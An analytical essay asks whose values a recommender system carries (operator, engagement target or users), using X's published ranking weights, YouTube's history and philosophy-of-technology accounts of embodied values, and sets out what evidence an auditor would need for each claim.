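# Whose values are at work in a recommender system: the operator's, the engagement target's or the users'

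## How a recommender ranks items, and three answers to whose values it carries

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social feed, videos, songs, news stories or products in a shop. It differs from a search engine mainly in that the user does not have to ask for anything in particular. Search results also vary much less from person to person, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Recommenders now determine a large part of what people see online. In 2018, YouTube's chief product officer said that they drove more than 70% of the time people spent watching on the site (cited in Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, 2023).

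No feed has room for everything, so every recommender favours some items over others. When it keeps favouring the same kind of thing, such as angry posts, famous people or one political party, the pattern looks like somebody's preference. That preference might belong to the operator, meaning the company that owns and runs the system, along with its owners, managers and engineers. It might come from the optimisation target, the measurable quantity that engineers set the system to increase. This is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Or the preference might belong to the users, since the system learns from what they do.

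### One request for a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes code for its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X released the current codebase on January 20, 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised it. The documentation that X (2026) issued with an update in May describes, stage by stage, how the system handles a request.

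When a user opens the app, the software fetches their recent history (likes, replies, shares) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates, the posts that might appear in the feed. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and the rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second group, the software turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose lists most closely match the user's. A first round of filters then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from authors or with keywords the user has muted.

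A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. These actions include liking, replying to, reposting, lingering over or reporting the post, and following or blocking its author. A post's score does not depend on which other posts are candidates.

Fifteen probabilities do not put posts in order. For that the system needs one number per post, and it gets it by adding up the predictions, each multiplied by a weight:

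score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The weight sets how much one predicted action counts. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower a post's score. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore, and a separate module inserts the advertisements. The whole procedure, from predictions to ordered feed, is the ranking rule.

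YouTube's engineers have described a similar arrangement. As Rieder and colleagues recount, a quick first stage cuts millions of videos to hundreds, and a second stage ranks those that remain using many more signals about the user.

Staff, the model, users and posters all shape the ranking. Staff at X chose which fifteen actions to predict, and they set the weights, the discount for repeated authors, the age at which a post becomes too old, and the definition of gore. The model estimates the probability of each action, using what it has learned from records of past behaviour. Users supply those records, along with their follows and mutes, and posters supply the items. X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and that the transformer does "all the heavy lifting". That is a fair description only of the prediction stage, where nobody writes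 down that a particular user likes football.

An outsider can see where the staff's decisions enter this pipeline, but not what those decisions were. When the code appeared in January, *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, pointed out that it seemed to lack the weights and that information about the model's training data was missing.

The targets that recommenders optimize for have changed over time. Early recommenders often optimized for clicks, which rewarded headlines that people clicked on and then regretted, as Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe in *What are you optimizing for?*. Engineers responded by counting the time a reader stayed on the page. YouTube followed a similar course in its published papers, preferring watch time to clicks in 2016 and separating engagement (clicking on a video) from satisfaction (liking it)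 in 2019. Each change fixed a fault in the previous measure but could introduce another. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

### Collaborative filtering

Most of this rests on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from what other people liked. It is usually credited to GroupLens, a system that Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) presented in *GroupLens*. It worked on Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board with more than 8,000 discussion groups and far more articles than anyone could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software measured how far each pair of readers had agreed in the past and used that to predict new ratings. In the paper's example, Ken has always agreed with Meg, tends to disagree with Lee, and shows no pattern either way with Nan. Meg rates a new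 article high and Lee rates it low, and both ratings raise the prediction for Ken. The prediction for Nan is lower, at 3.75, because she has partly agreed with Lee before.

That calculation doesn't take into account what the article is about. Earlier systems needed people who knew the content. Grundy, a book recommender from 1983, relied on staff to describe each book by hand, and some Usenet groups had a moderator who approved or rejected every submission. Resnick and colleagues regarded the moderator as a crude collaborative filter with a single rater. GroupLens could put a group of people in that role, and a different group for each reader, which suited Usenet because tastes differed and there were far too many articles for one editor. Rieder and colleagues describe the result as a market in which users' actions set the relative value of items. They think recommenders have such trouble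 with misinformation and political extremism partly because the method never included a judgement about content.

GroupLens asked people to rate articles, and advised them to give each one the rating they wished the system had predicted. The reading software also timed how long they spent on an article, but the 1994 prediction servers ignored the timings. X's model, by contrast, predicts lingering as one of its fifteen actions, and none of the fifteen resembles a considered mark out of five. A user who stares at an unpleasant post for ten seconds adds to the data even if they wouldn't recommend the post to anyone.

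### The problem as posed for YouTube

Rieder and colleagues describe this difficulty at YouTube. The company's employees define the optimisation targets, which are called reward functions when a system learns by trial and error. These decisions matter a great deal, but they do not fully determine what the system recommends. Its recommendations also depend on what enormous numbers of people upload, watch, like and comment on, and they change as that behaviour changes.

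Suppose two platforms run identical code with identical weights, and both give predicted replies a heavy weight. On one, people mostly reply to ask questions about recipes. On the other, they mostly reply to insult each other's politicians. The first feed fills up with cooking and the second with quarrels, although no engineer at either company has expressed a view about food or politics. But an engineer at each company did decide to weight replies heavily, and could undo that decision.

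Now take the case that Rieder and colleagues use: radical political videos turn up in YouTube's recommendations. One reading is that they reveal the company's ideological preferences. Another is that the company has taken a laissez-faire attitude, declining to act as an editor, and divisive videos have risen because people engage with them more. A list of recommended videos fits either reading. The question, they write, is "whose value commitments are at work here", and they call it exceedingly difficult to answer. (A value commitment is a standing disposition to treat something as worth promoting or protecting. Whether an artefact can have one at all is a matter of dispute.)

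The two readings also overlap. Rieder and colleagues suspect that YouTube's engineers know very well how their system broadly behaves. If so, the company is choosing when to leave it alone. It has not always done so. In 2019 it announced that it would limit recommendations of "borderline" videos, such as those promoting fake miracle cures, and it later reported that the time people in the United States spent on such videos through recommendations had fallen by more than half.

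### Three answers

Critics of the platforms tend to point at the operator. Their strongest case is that the company built the system, chose the target, watches the results every day and can change them whenever it likes, so whatever the system continues to favour is something the company wants or is at least willing to accept. Some critics think the company's motive is money. Clegg (2021), who opposed this camp and was then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, summed it up in *You and the Algorithm* by pointing to the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, in which engineers in an imaginary control room turn dials to manipulate a teenage boy, and to Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in Los Angeles that heard a version of the charge, in which technology companies were accused of creating "addiction machines".

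Other critics focus on politics, and their argument has become harder to make. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted by Leibniz-HBI, says earlier versions of X's code openly favored Musk's posts, but he finds no such lines in the 2026 version. He argues that Musk no longer needs them because the model has learned from users' reactions that anger keeps people on the platform, and angry content helps the populist right. This is still an accusation against the owner, but it now depends on him knowing about the effect and welcoming it rather than on an instruction, and the code can't show whether he does.

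Economists and former platform engineers more often point to the incentive. On their account, a feed can promote outrage without anyone at the company liking it. If every manager were replaced by someone with no politics and excellent intentions, but the advertising business and the engagement target stayed, the feed would look much the same. Steven Roberts of Monash University, quoted by eNCA, says that "outrage drives engagement and engagement drives profit". YouTube took in about $15 billion from advertising in 2019, and Rieder and colleagues describe the profit motive as a constant pressure on every design decision there. The incentive can also explain why YouTube revised its policies and technology after advertisers left in protest at what their advertisements were appearing beside. People with an engineering background tend to look for the incentive in the ranking formula. CSMaP's *What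 Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?* reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, did this when Twitter released an earlier formula in 2023, and concluded that replies were the signal that mattered most.

Incentives don't fully explain the choice of target, though, because profit does not dictate a single one. In their 2022 survey of the field, Stray and colleagues note that in many settings better content ranking does not translate directly into revenue, and that a subscription service has to care whether people are still customers next year. If several targets would have been about equally profitable, then the operator chose among them, and its values are part of the answer too.

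The platforms themselves say the values come from user practice, meaning what users and posters together do on the platform, including how they adapt to the ranking. On this view, the system's preferences are all learned from people, and if the feed is full of quarrels, that is because people start quarrels and join in. Clegg subtitled his essay "It Takes Two to Tango" and wrote that "we need to look at ourselves in the mirror", a line quoted in City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a more practical version of the case to Australian journalists in September 2026. He said that engagement can fall by half when people switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction also drops sharply, according to Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. He also argued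 that creators who depend on the app for an audience would suffer, as Hutchinson reported in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (2026).

Mosseri's first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ranking rule designed to increase engagement should do so, and people who blame the engagement target would agree. His remark about satisfaction is more relevant because it concerns what users want, not only what they do. A 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, mentioned by eNCA, is also relevant for this reason. Only one in five respondents said they would turn personalised recommendations off.

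Companies have an obvious interest in the user-practice answer. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley’s Myth of the Empowered User* dismisses it on roughly those grounds, as a story about free and well-informed choosers that distracts from a feed built for profit. But the companies' interest doesn't make the answer wrong. Stray and his 2022 co-authors, who include academics as well as company researchers, also find it hard to separate a recommender's effects from what users create, watch and share across several platforms.

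A more awkward objection is that user practice is partly a product of the ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread and gradually make more of them, which changes the supply for everyone. The inventors of GroupLens expected a similar effect in 1994, but hoped it would benefit readers, because few people would see bad articles and so fewer would bother to write them. If posters adapt in this way, a company that says its feed reflects its users is partly describing the effects of its own ranking.

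### What turns on the answer

The question of whose values a recommender carries has immediate legal and political stakes. On December 2, 2026, Instagram gave American teenagers a way to opt out of its ranking, the first part of a settlement that its parent company, Meta, had reached over social media harms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). In September, Australia's government was consulting on broader rules that would require platforms to let any user set a chronological feed as the default (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*).

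An opt-out makes most sense if the ranking rule adds something that users did not choose and would be better off without. If the problem comes from what users do, people who opt out will still see many of the same quarrels among the accounts they follow, and will lose some posts they liked. If it comes from the incentive, an opt-out helps only the minority who use it, so a regulator would do better to act against the target, or the advertising model behind it, at every company at once. If a particular operator wanted the result, the natural remedy is a legal case against that operator, with internal documents and witnesses, and identifiable people would be to blame.

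Engineers face the same choice when they redesign a feed. They can change the weights, on the assumption that the weights are at fault. They can train the model on different signals, such as survey answers. Or they can give users controls, though the operator still decides which controls exist. In June 2026, Instagram extended its tools for adjusting the ranking to its main feed, but Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow.

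## Deciding what would count as a value of the system

The sentence "this feed values quarrels" can mean that the feed's makers think quarrelling is good. It can also mean that somebody built the ranking rule, or part of it, to produce quarrels. It can mean that the system ranks posts much as it would if it were trying to promote quarrels, or that more quarrels happen because people use the feed. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

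Suppose a team weights predicted replies heavily because it hopes for conversation, and angry posts turn out to draw the most replies. Nobody on the team likes quarrels or set out to cause them, yet the feed keeps putting them at the top. This doesn't show that the feed causes more quarrels, since the same people might have fought just as much on another app. Other feeds differ in what their teams want, what they rank highly and what they cause.

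| The feed | Makers think quarrels are good | Somebody built it to produce quarrels | It ranks as if promoting quarrels | It causes more quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team weights replies to encourage conversation, and angry posts win | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| The owner loves a fight, but engineers tuned the feed to keep subscribers, and it is placid | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff who dislike quarrels add a "debate" slot to earn advertising money, and users scroll past it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
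| Posts appear in order of time, and election night ends in a brawl | No | No | No | Yes |

Public arguments about feeds tend to confuse what a feed does with what its operator intends. A critic shows that angry posts rank high and concludes that the company wants anger. A spokesperson answers that nobody designed the feed that way, which may be true but doesn't refute the critic's observation. Philosophers of technology have been arguing about the same distinction since at least 1980, mostly using bridges, guns and dikes as examples, and they disagree mainly about which side of it should be called a "value".

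### Bridges, guns and the neutrality thesis

In the most famous example from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (Daedalus, 1980), Langdon Winner says that the New York planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses to pass under, which kept Black residents who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Miller treats it as true for the sake of argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* If it is true, it is an easy case, because the maker's prejudice, the design, the bridge's daily operation and the result all point in the same direction.

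Recommenders seldom fit that pattern. A learned ranking is closer to another of Winner's examples, the mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. The harvester suited large growers and helped drive out small ones. Winner did not think anybody had plotted against the small growers, but still counted the machine as political because its design fitted one group's interests so much better than another's. By that standard, a ranking can be biased towards quarrels even if none of its engineers wanted to promote them. But we can't tell from this standard whose politics the machine has.

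Miller also adopts Winner's distinction between a kind of technology and a single example of it. A finding that one feed promotes quarrels might apply to every feed that ranks by engagement or only to that feed. If the same code can fill one platform with recipes and another with insults, it is safer to assume the finding applies only to that feed, and an auditor should be wary of generalising to all recommenders.

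The opposing view is the value neutrality thesis, which holds that technological artefacts do not have values. Philosophers rarely defend it outright, but Heyndels identifies Pitt (2014) as one clear exception. *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, Pitt's chapter in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (Kroes and Verbeek, 2014), defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement moves them to act. On this definition, a bridge has no values because it cannot endorse anything. Pitt recognises that this risks settling the question by definition and adds two arguments that depend on it less directly.

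One problem is deciding whose value an object embodies. Virginia Tech's football stadium may represent prestige to the president, school pride to the students and a professional career to the players, so it is unclear which of these values the stadium would embody. The other problem is locating the value in the object. Pitt asks the reader to take the blueprint of a Moses overpass and point to the racism. The blueprint shows the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks one measurement as expressing a value and the other as plain engineering.

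The blueprint argument is weaker for the scoring formula than for the neural network itself. The network consists of an enormous quantity of unlabelled learned numbers, but the formula that turns its predictions into a ranking is easier to read than a blueprint. If one predicted reply counts as much as ten predicted likes, anyone who has the formula can see how the system trades one against the other. These weights express relative worth, which the height of a bridge does not. However, they compare replies with likes, and the formula contains no term for quarrels.

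The values that go into making an artefact don't cancel out just because there are many of them, so Pitt's stadium argument doesn't show that we might as well call the artefact neutral. If one manager doubled the weight on replies, that manager changed the feed in a particular direction, whatever advertisers and users valued in it.

Miller answers Pitt by separating whether a value is present from whether anybody can find it. City benches with high bars between the seats keep homeless people from lying down, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice what the bars are for. Miller also proposes a different definition, on which a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, by how much people care about them or by how things ought to be. On this definition, the weights in a ranking rule are not values merely because they put posts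 in order, and whether that order reflects what anybody cares about is in dispute. Pitt's wording excludes the weights by definition, but neither definition should be allowed to settle whether they are values.

Miller offers a test that is more useful for an auditor. An artefact may be said to embody a value if its function is value-laden, certain features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Gregor Wiedemann says earlier versions of X's code raised the scores of the owner's own posts, and such code would probably pass the test. A heavy weight on replies would not, because an engineer could reasonably have chosen it to encourage conversation. The test is therefore strict, and it will miss any feature that has another reasonable justification.

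Miller's reason for taking talk of values in things seriously also needs adjusting for software. He stresses that artefacts last, so the values in them still have effects after the designers have left. An overpass stands for decades, but staff can change a ranking weight in an afternoon, and any value it carries lasts only until they do. The decision to keep a feature of a recommender is therefore at least as good evidence of the system's values as the decision to add it.

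### Intended, embodied and realised values

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, set conditions that many later writers start from. An artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and if using it serves the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker doesn't embody well-being either, because using it doesn't serve well-being, even though it was designed to.

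The account distinguishes intended, realised and embodied values, which people often confuse. Intended values are those the designers aimed at. Realised values are those that actually come about in use. Embodied values are those the designers intended and that proper use of the system brings about. A realised value is not necessarily embodied, because it may result from an accident or misuse. One viral brawl therefore shows very little about a feed's design, just as one crash does not show that a self-driving car's design is unsafe.

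The feed that weights replies to encourage conversation is in the same position as the pacemaker. On this account, it does not embody conversation, because its designers aimed at conversation but didn't achieve it. It does not embody quarrels either, however many it produces, because its designers never aimed at them.

A later extension of the account to AI systems considers almost this case, a recommender that its designers built to serve customers but that steadily contributes to filter bubbles and echo chambers. It proposes that the system *fails to embody* respect and truth, rather than embodying their opposites, and that designers who have seen the harm recur are then obliged to redesign the system. This preserves the link to intention, but the verdict sounds milder than the situation, because a reader of the feed could not tell a system that embodies hostility from one that reliably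 fails to embody civility.

The argument for requiring intention is that without it an object would embody every possible use, so a bread knife would count as a murder weapon. This is persuasive for knives but less so for feeds, because someone who writes an angry reply is using the reply button as designed, and the result can't be set aside as misuse. When ordinary use produces the same result year after year, calling that result unintended does little to explain it.

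A further difficulty is that AI systems learn and evolve, which, van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, makes them more prone to unintended consequences than older technologies and harder to control. The extended account deals with this by looking at the system's parts: people, ordinary artefacts, the rules people follow, artificial agents that adapt to their surroundings, and rules written into code. The whole system embodies a value if it serves that value because of parts that somebody designed to serve it. Nobody needs to have designed the whole system, so the account can apply to a large recommender, which nobody designs as a whole.

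A system can also lose a value that its designers put there. Suppose the team wants a more civil feed and adds a filter that lowers the scores of insulting posts. It works for a while, but posters discover that the filter misses sarcasm, sarcastic posts collect replies, and the model learns to predict and promote them. Within months the feed is as hostile as before, although the filter is unchanged. On the extended account, the system no longer embodies civility. A model can also pick up a pattern from its users, but the pattern becomes an embodied value only if somebody notices it and then redesigns or maintains the system for its sake. Determining whether the operator's staff did so requires internal evidence of what they intended and foresaw.

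### What the feed makes easy

The affordance account grew out of dissatisfaction with the focus on designers' intentions. Its defenders point out that a design choice is a poor guide to the reason behind it. A carpenter may use wood because it is cheap, local or smooth to the touch. Similarly, a team may weight replies heavily to encourage conversation, to please advertisers or because a competitor did, and its members may have had different reasons. If a second company copied the code exactly for reasons of its own, judging values by intentions would have the odd result that two identical systems embody different values.

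An affordance is something that an object makes possible for certain people in certain circumstances. A chair affords sitting to an adult and perhaps not to a toddler. According to the account, an artefact embodies a positive value when it gives some group of people, under given conditions, an ability there is reason to welcome, and a negative value when there is reason to oppose the ability. Nobody has to use the ability for this to hold, so a rifle that no one ever fires still affords killing.

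This approach is attractive for a learned ranking. If the ranking gives replies a heavy weight, any poster can easily reach thousands of strangers by insulting somebody, whatever the engineers intended. The effect also depends on the users. On a platform of cooks who ignore provocation, an insult gets no replies, so the same code need not carry the same value there. But this flexibility makes it harder to attribute the value. On this account, the artefact and its circumstances are both necessary and neither has priority, so there is no way to divide the credit or the blame between the ranking rule and the users.

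Its defenders also have to keep the number of affordances from growing without limit, since almost anything can be used to kill. In the comic short film *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, a man does it with a spoon, over years. The defenders therefore grade affordances by how many people gain the ability, how likely those people are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. An auditor could measure all three. They could take a sample of ordinary accounts and measure how much further their insulting posts travel than their polite posts on the same subjects.

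The harder problem is that an affordance helps someone who is trying to do something. This describes the professional provocateur, but not two strangers who drift into an argument about garlic, since neither was trying to start one. It describes readers least of all, because the feed chooses posts for them before they have tried to do anything. It is also unclear whose abilities should count. The same ranking gives a poster reach and an advertiser an audience, and there may be reason to welcome one and oppose the other.

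### Purposes that nobody chose

We can say what a thing is for without referring to anyone's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that discussions of function focus on its goal-directed character and on the difficulties this causes in biology, where no designer had the goal. Larry Wright suggested in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan tied function to copying. Roughly, a thing has a function if its ancestors did something that helps explain why copies of them exist.

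Platforms run a similar process. In an A/B test, engineers show one random group of users the current ranking and another group a modified version, then keep the modification if it raises some measure. Rieder and colleagues report that all three papers in which YouTube's engineers described their recommender mention such tests on the live site. After hundreds of tests, many features of a ranking are there because they raised the measure.

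Suppose an engineer reduces the penalty on posts from unfamiliar accounts, replies rise by half a percent, and the change goes live without anyone asking why. Replies rose because quarrelsome posts now reached more people. Has the reduced penalty acquired the function of spreading quarrels?

On the functional account, the ranking seems to have the purpose of spreading quarrels in a limited sense, though no one intended it. A heart contracts, which moves blood, which delivers oxygen, and each step helps explain why there are hearts. Quarrels are a similar middle step, because the change to the ranking raised replies through them, and so they are part of why it was kept. Any lasting bitterness among users came afterwards and did not affect the test result, so it is a side effect, like the heart's thumping noise. The account therefore doesn't give the ranking the purpose of making a country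 angrier, unless the anger itself brought people back to reply again before the test ended.

Christopher Boorse pointed out a well-known weakness in Wright's formula in 1976. Obesity can keep a man from exercising, and the lack of exercise keeps him obese. The obesity persists because of what it does, but nobody would say its function is to prevent exercise. Feeds have similar loops. If quarrels drive calm users away, the behaviour that trains the next model comes increasingly from people who like to quarrel, and the pattern continues without anyone testing or choosing it. Millikan's theory rules out the obesity case because it requires a history of copying. Whether it also rules out the feed's loop depends on whether a retrained model counts as a copy of the last one, and I doubt the theory was designed to settle that.

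Another complication is that, in a company, people do the selecting, because they chose the measure and the rule for keeping changes. A breeder who mates only the fastest dogs may end up with nervous ones without ever wanting that, but the breeder did decide to select for speed and ignore everything else. Staff who keep whatever raises replies have likewise made a decision, and a very open-ended one. A function is also not the same as a value. Kidneys have the function of cleaning blood, but nobody supposes that they care about clean blood.

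### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Critics of large institutions often use a shorter argument, that the purpose of a system is what it does. The saying comes from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) to organisations. He thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. By this argument, if a feed spreads quarrels, then spreading quarrels is its purpose.

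In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in a post called *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He argued that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients does not exist to cure only two-thirds, and that Ukraine's army does not exist to be stuck in a stalemate. Systems have opponents and limited means, so what they do is often the best they can manage. Defenders replied that Beer was advising analysts to start from behaviour instead of mission statements, and that the slogan applies to results that persist when the people in charge could change them.

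Alexander's examples show that the slogan is false as worded. They do not refute the defenders' version, but that is a different claim, which needs evidence about what those people knew and what they would have had to give up to change the system. It fits a feed better than a hospital, because an operator can lower the weight on replies, though it may lose revenue and some posts that users enjoyed, whereas doctors cannot cure the remaining third of patients by editing a number.

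The slogan also gives no way to choose among the many things a system does. A feed spreads quarrels, sells advertisements, circulates wedding photographs and heats data centres. Asking, as Wright does, which of these effects explains why the feature is there at least narrows the list. For example, a hospital fails to cure some patients, but those failures do not explain why a city keeps it open.

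### The recommender as a normative agent

Rieder and colleagues suggest that researchers can also study the recommender itself as a "normative agent", without separating the contributions of engineers, posters and viewers or deciding whose values are at work. They mean that it steers people and treats some items as better than others, which does not require a mind. Researchers can then ask what the system recommends, whether it favours popular items or draws people towards niches, and how this changes over time.

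An earlier study by Rieder and other colleagues did this with YouTube's search results. The rankings swung between a mode in which recent videos came first and divisive material made for YouTube dominated, and one in which traditional media and less polarised views were prominent. Establishing this took no internal company documents, and it is a finding about values in the sense that matters to viewers, who encounter the ranking and never the engineers. The method also catches patterns that arise only when the code and its users interact, which someone reading the code would miss. *Beyond Possessive Agency* goes further and argues that YouTube and TikTok produce a relational form of agency, which British and European rules overlook because they treat agency as something an individual possesses.

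The approach cannot establish who is to blame. Suppose the divisive mode becomes more common after an election. Engineers may have altered the ranking, posters may have uploaded more divisive videos, or viewers may have clicked on more of them, and the rankings alone would look much the same in each case. Saying that "the system" favoured division is accurate but holds nobody responsible, so a careless company could be quite comfortable with that description.

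Rieder and colleagues suspect that YouTube's engineers know how the system behaves, and they infer from this that there is intentionality behind what outsiders observe. They may be right, but the inference reintroduces a claim about the makers that no number of search results can support. Knowing that a result will follow is also different from aiming at it, and the difference matters a good deal in the law and ethics of responsibility.

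### Whether an incentive can hold a value

An incentive could keep the feed the same under new managers without valuing anything. A drought explains why all the farmers in a district dig wells, whatever they think of wells, but the drought does not value water. Similarly, an advertising market pays for attention, and would pay as much for recipes as for other content if recipes held people's attention as long.

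Under Pitt's definition, an incentive cannot have values because it cannot endorse anything. Miller's definition is less restrictive, since prices do rank outcomes by how much somebody wants them. But advertising prices reflect the wants of advertisers, who want an audience and most of whom don't want a quarrel, so the value would be theirs.

An incentive can still bias what happens on a platform, even toward an outcome that nobody there values. A post on the website of the technology-ethics institute IEET examines David Morrow's argument that technologies are not always neutral, because they change how easy or hard people's options are and can create collective action problems. If a ranking makes rudeness the easiest way to reach an audience, each poster has a reason to be a little ruder than the next, although all of them might prefer a calmer place.

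If somebody turns the pressure into a rule, that rule can embody a value. On the extended account of embodiment, a rule, much like an artefact, embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and following it serves the value. For example, a company might let engineers release a change only if replies do not fall, and require them to reverse it otherwise. Somebody wrote that rule to protect engagement, and it does, so it can embody a commitment to engagement even if the engineers who follow it would rather build something else. Nobody designed the general need to make money, so that need can only explain why the company adopted the rule.

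### The evidence each claim needs

A claim about the makers' values needs evidence about particular people, and the best evidence is what they did when acting on the alleged value meant giving something up. Public statements are weaker evidence, whether they support the claim or contradict it. Executives who block a change that would reduce quarrels without reducing revenue begin to look as if they like quarrels. If they block such changes only when revenue would fall, a concern for money explains their conduct just as well.

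Design documents are the natural place to look for the values a feature was designed to serve. Miller mentions a computer game for teaching girls to program whose design documents named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Such documents establish an aim, but one must still show that the feature achieves it, since a feature, like a bad pacemaker, can fail to do what it was designed to do. If a feature was kept because of a test, the useful evidence is the record of which measure decided the test and which posts moved that measure. This record can show that a feature was kept because of quarrels, even if no employee ever mentioned them.

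An auditor with enough rankings can study a recommender's behaviour from outside. The auditor compares quarrelsome posts with calm ones that are otherwise similar, especially where quarrelling doesn't bring replies, such as on a subject where quarrelsome posts get few of them. If the feed stops promoting quarrelsome posts there, it was promoting them elsewhere because they drew replies. If it still promotes them, something else in the ranking favours quarrels.

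To support a claim about a feed's effects, researchers need to know what people would have done without the feed or with a different one. They therefore need a comparison group, preferably randomly assigned, and some information about what its members do elsewhere, because a quarrel that disappears from one app may have moved to another.

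## Reading the target, the weights and the documents

An operator leaves a written record of its recommender in code, settings files, engineering papers and help pages. An auditor can read these without seeing any user's feed. Some of the choices in them can't have come from users, who like and reply to posts but don't decide how much a reply counts relative to a like.

### What a weight can decide

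Most large platforms rank posts as X does, by multiplying each predicted action by its weight and adding up the results. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the 2023 version of X's system a standard design, but noted that no major platform had published its weights before.

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Suppose the system is ranking two posts for one user and counts only likes and replies.

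| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 13.5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a photo of a garden | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.105 |
| Post B, a jab at a politician | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.055 |

Under Twitter's weights, post B (the jab) scores far higher than post A (the garden). With a reply weight of 1, post A scores almost twice as high as post B. The predicted behaviour is identical in both cases, so the change in order comes entirely from a number that staff chose. The order switches at a reply weight of 3, above which post B ranks first.

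Users can reverse the order too. If the reply weight stays at 13.5 but the chance of a reply to post B falls from 3% to 1% because this user has grown tired of politics, post B scores 0.16 and comes just behind post A. Staff and users therefore both affect the order, but one employee can reorder everybody's feed by editing the weight, while a user who stops replying changes little beyond their own feed.

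Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. A reply has a weight of 13.5 and a like has a weight of 0.5, so raising the chance of a reply by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising the chance of a like by 27 percentage points.

The number 27 also appears as the value of a reply in retweets rather than likes. CSMaP took that figure from a readme file that Jeff Allen had found in the release, which also gives 75 for a reply that the author responds to. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, gives a reply a weight of 13.5, which equals 27 likes. Both weights are probably right for different dates, with 27 apparently in the first version and 13.5 in the second. Narayanan noted that the file on GitHub, the site where Twitter published its code, had already changed once since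 the release, and Landian News reports that Twitter replaced the original weights with new ones. Post B still beats post A under the earlier weight, by 0.835 to 0.235, but a critic who applies that weight to the new system doubles the importance of replies.

X has since changed other weights, which Mick tracks from release to release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick is an X user who reads the code with the help of an AI model, so his findings are leads for an auditor to check. He reports that the weight on "not interested", a button that users press to see less of something, went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, in early December, −55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10% and the last is almost exactly 5%, which looks more like manual adjustment than a statistical fit.

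The penalty in that series became slightly milder relative to likes, even though the series seems to show a company taking its users' dislikes increasingly seriously. The weight on a like rose over the same months from 0.5 to 0.708. One point of "not interested" offset about 86 points of liking in August and about 79 in December.

### Why a large weight need not mean a strong preference

X published its working weights on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and PostEverywhere, which sells social media scheduling software, gives the rest of the 2023 list.

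| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | none | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for negative feedback in general | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | no separate weight | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | no separate weight | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

The weights in this table multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action. The formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already received, and a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Many people instead read the table as a list of what X cares about and how much. They divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, Antipov reports, X's developers added an explanation to the code.

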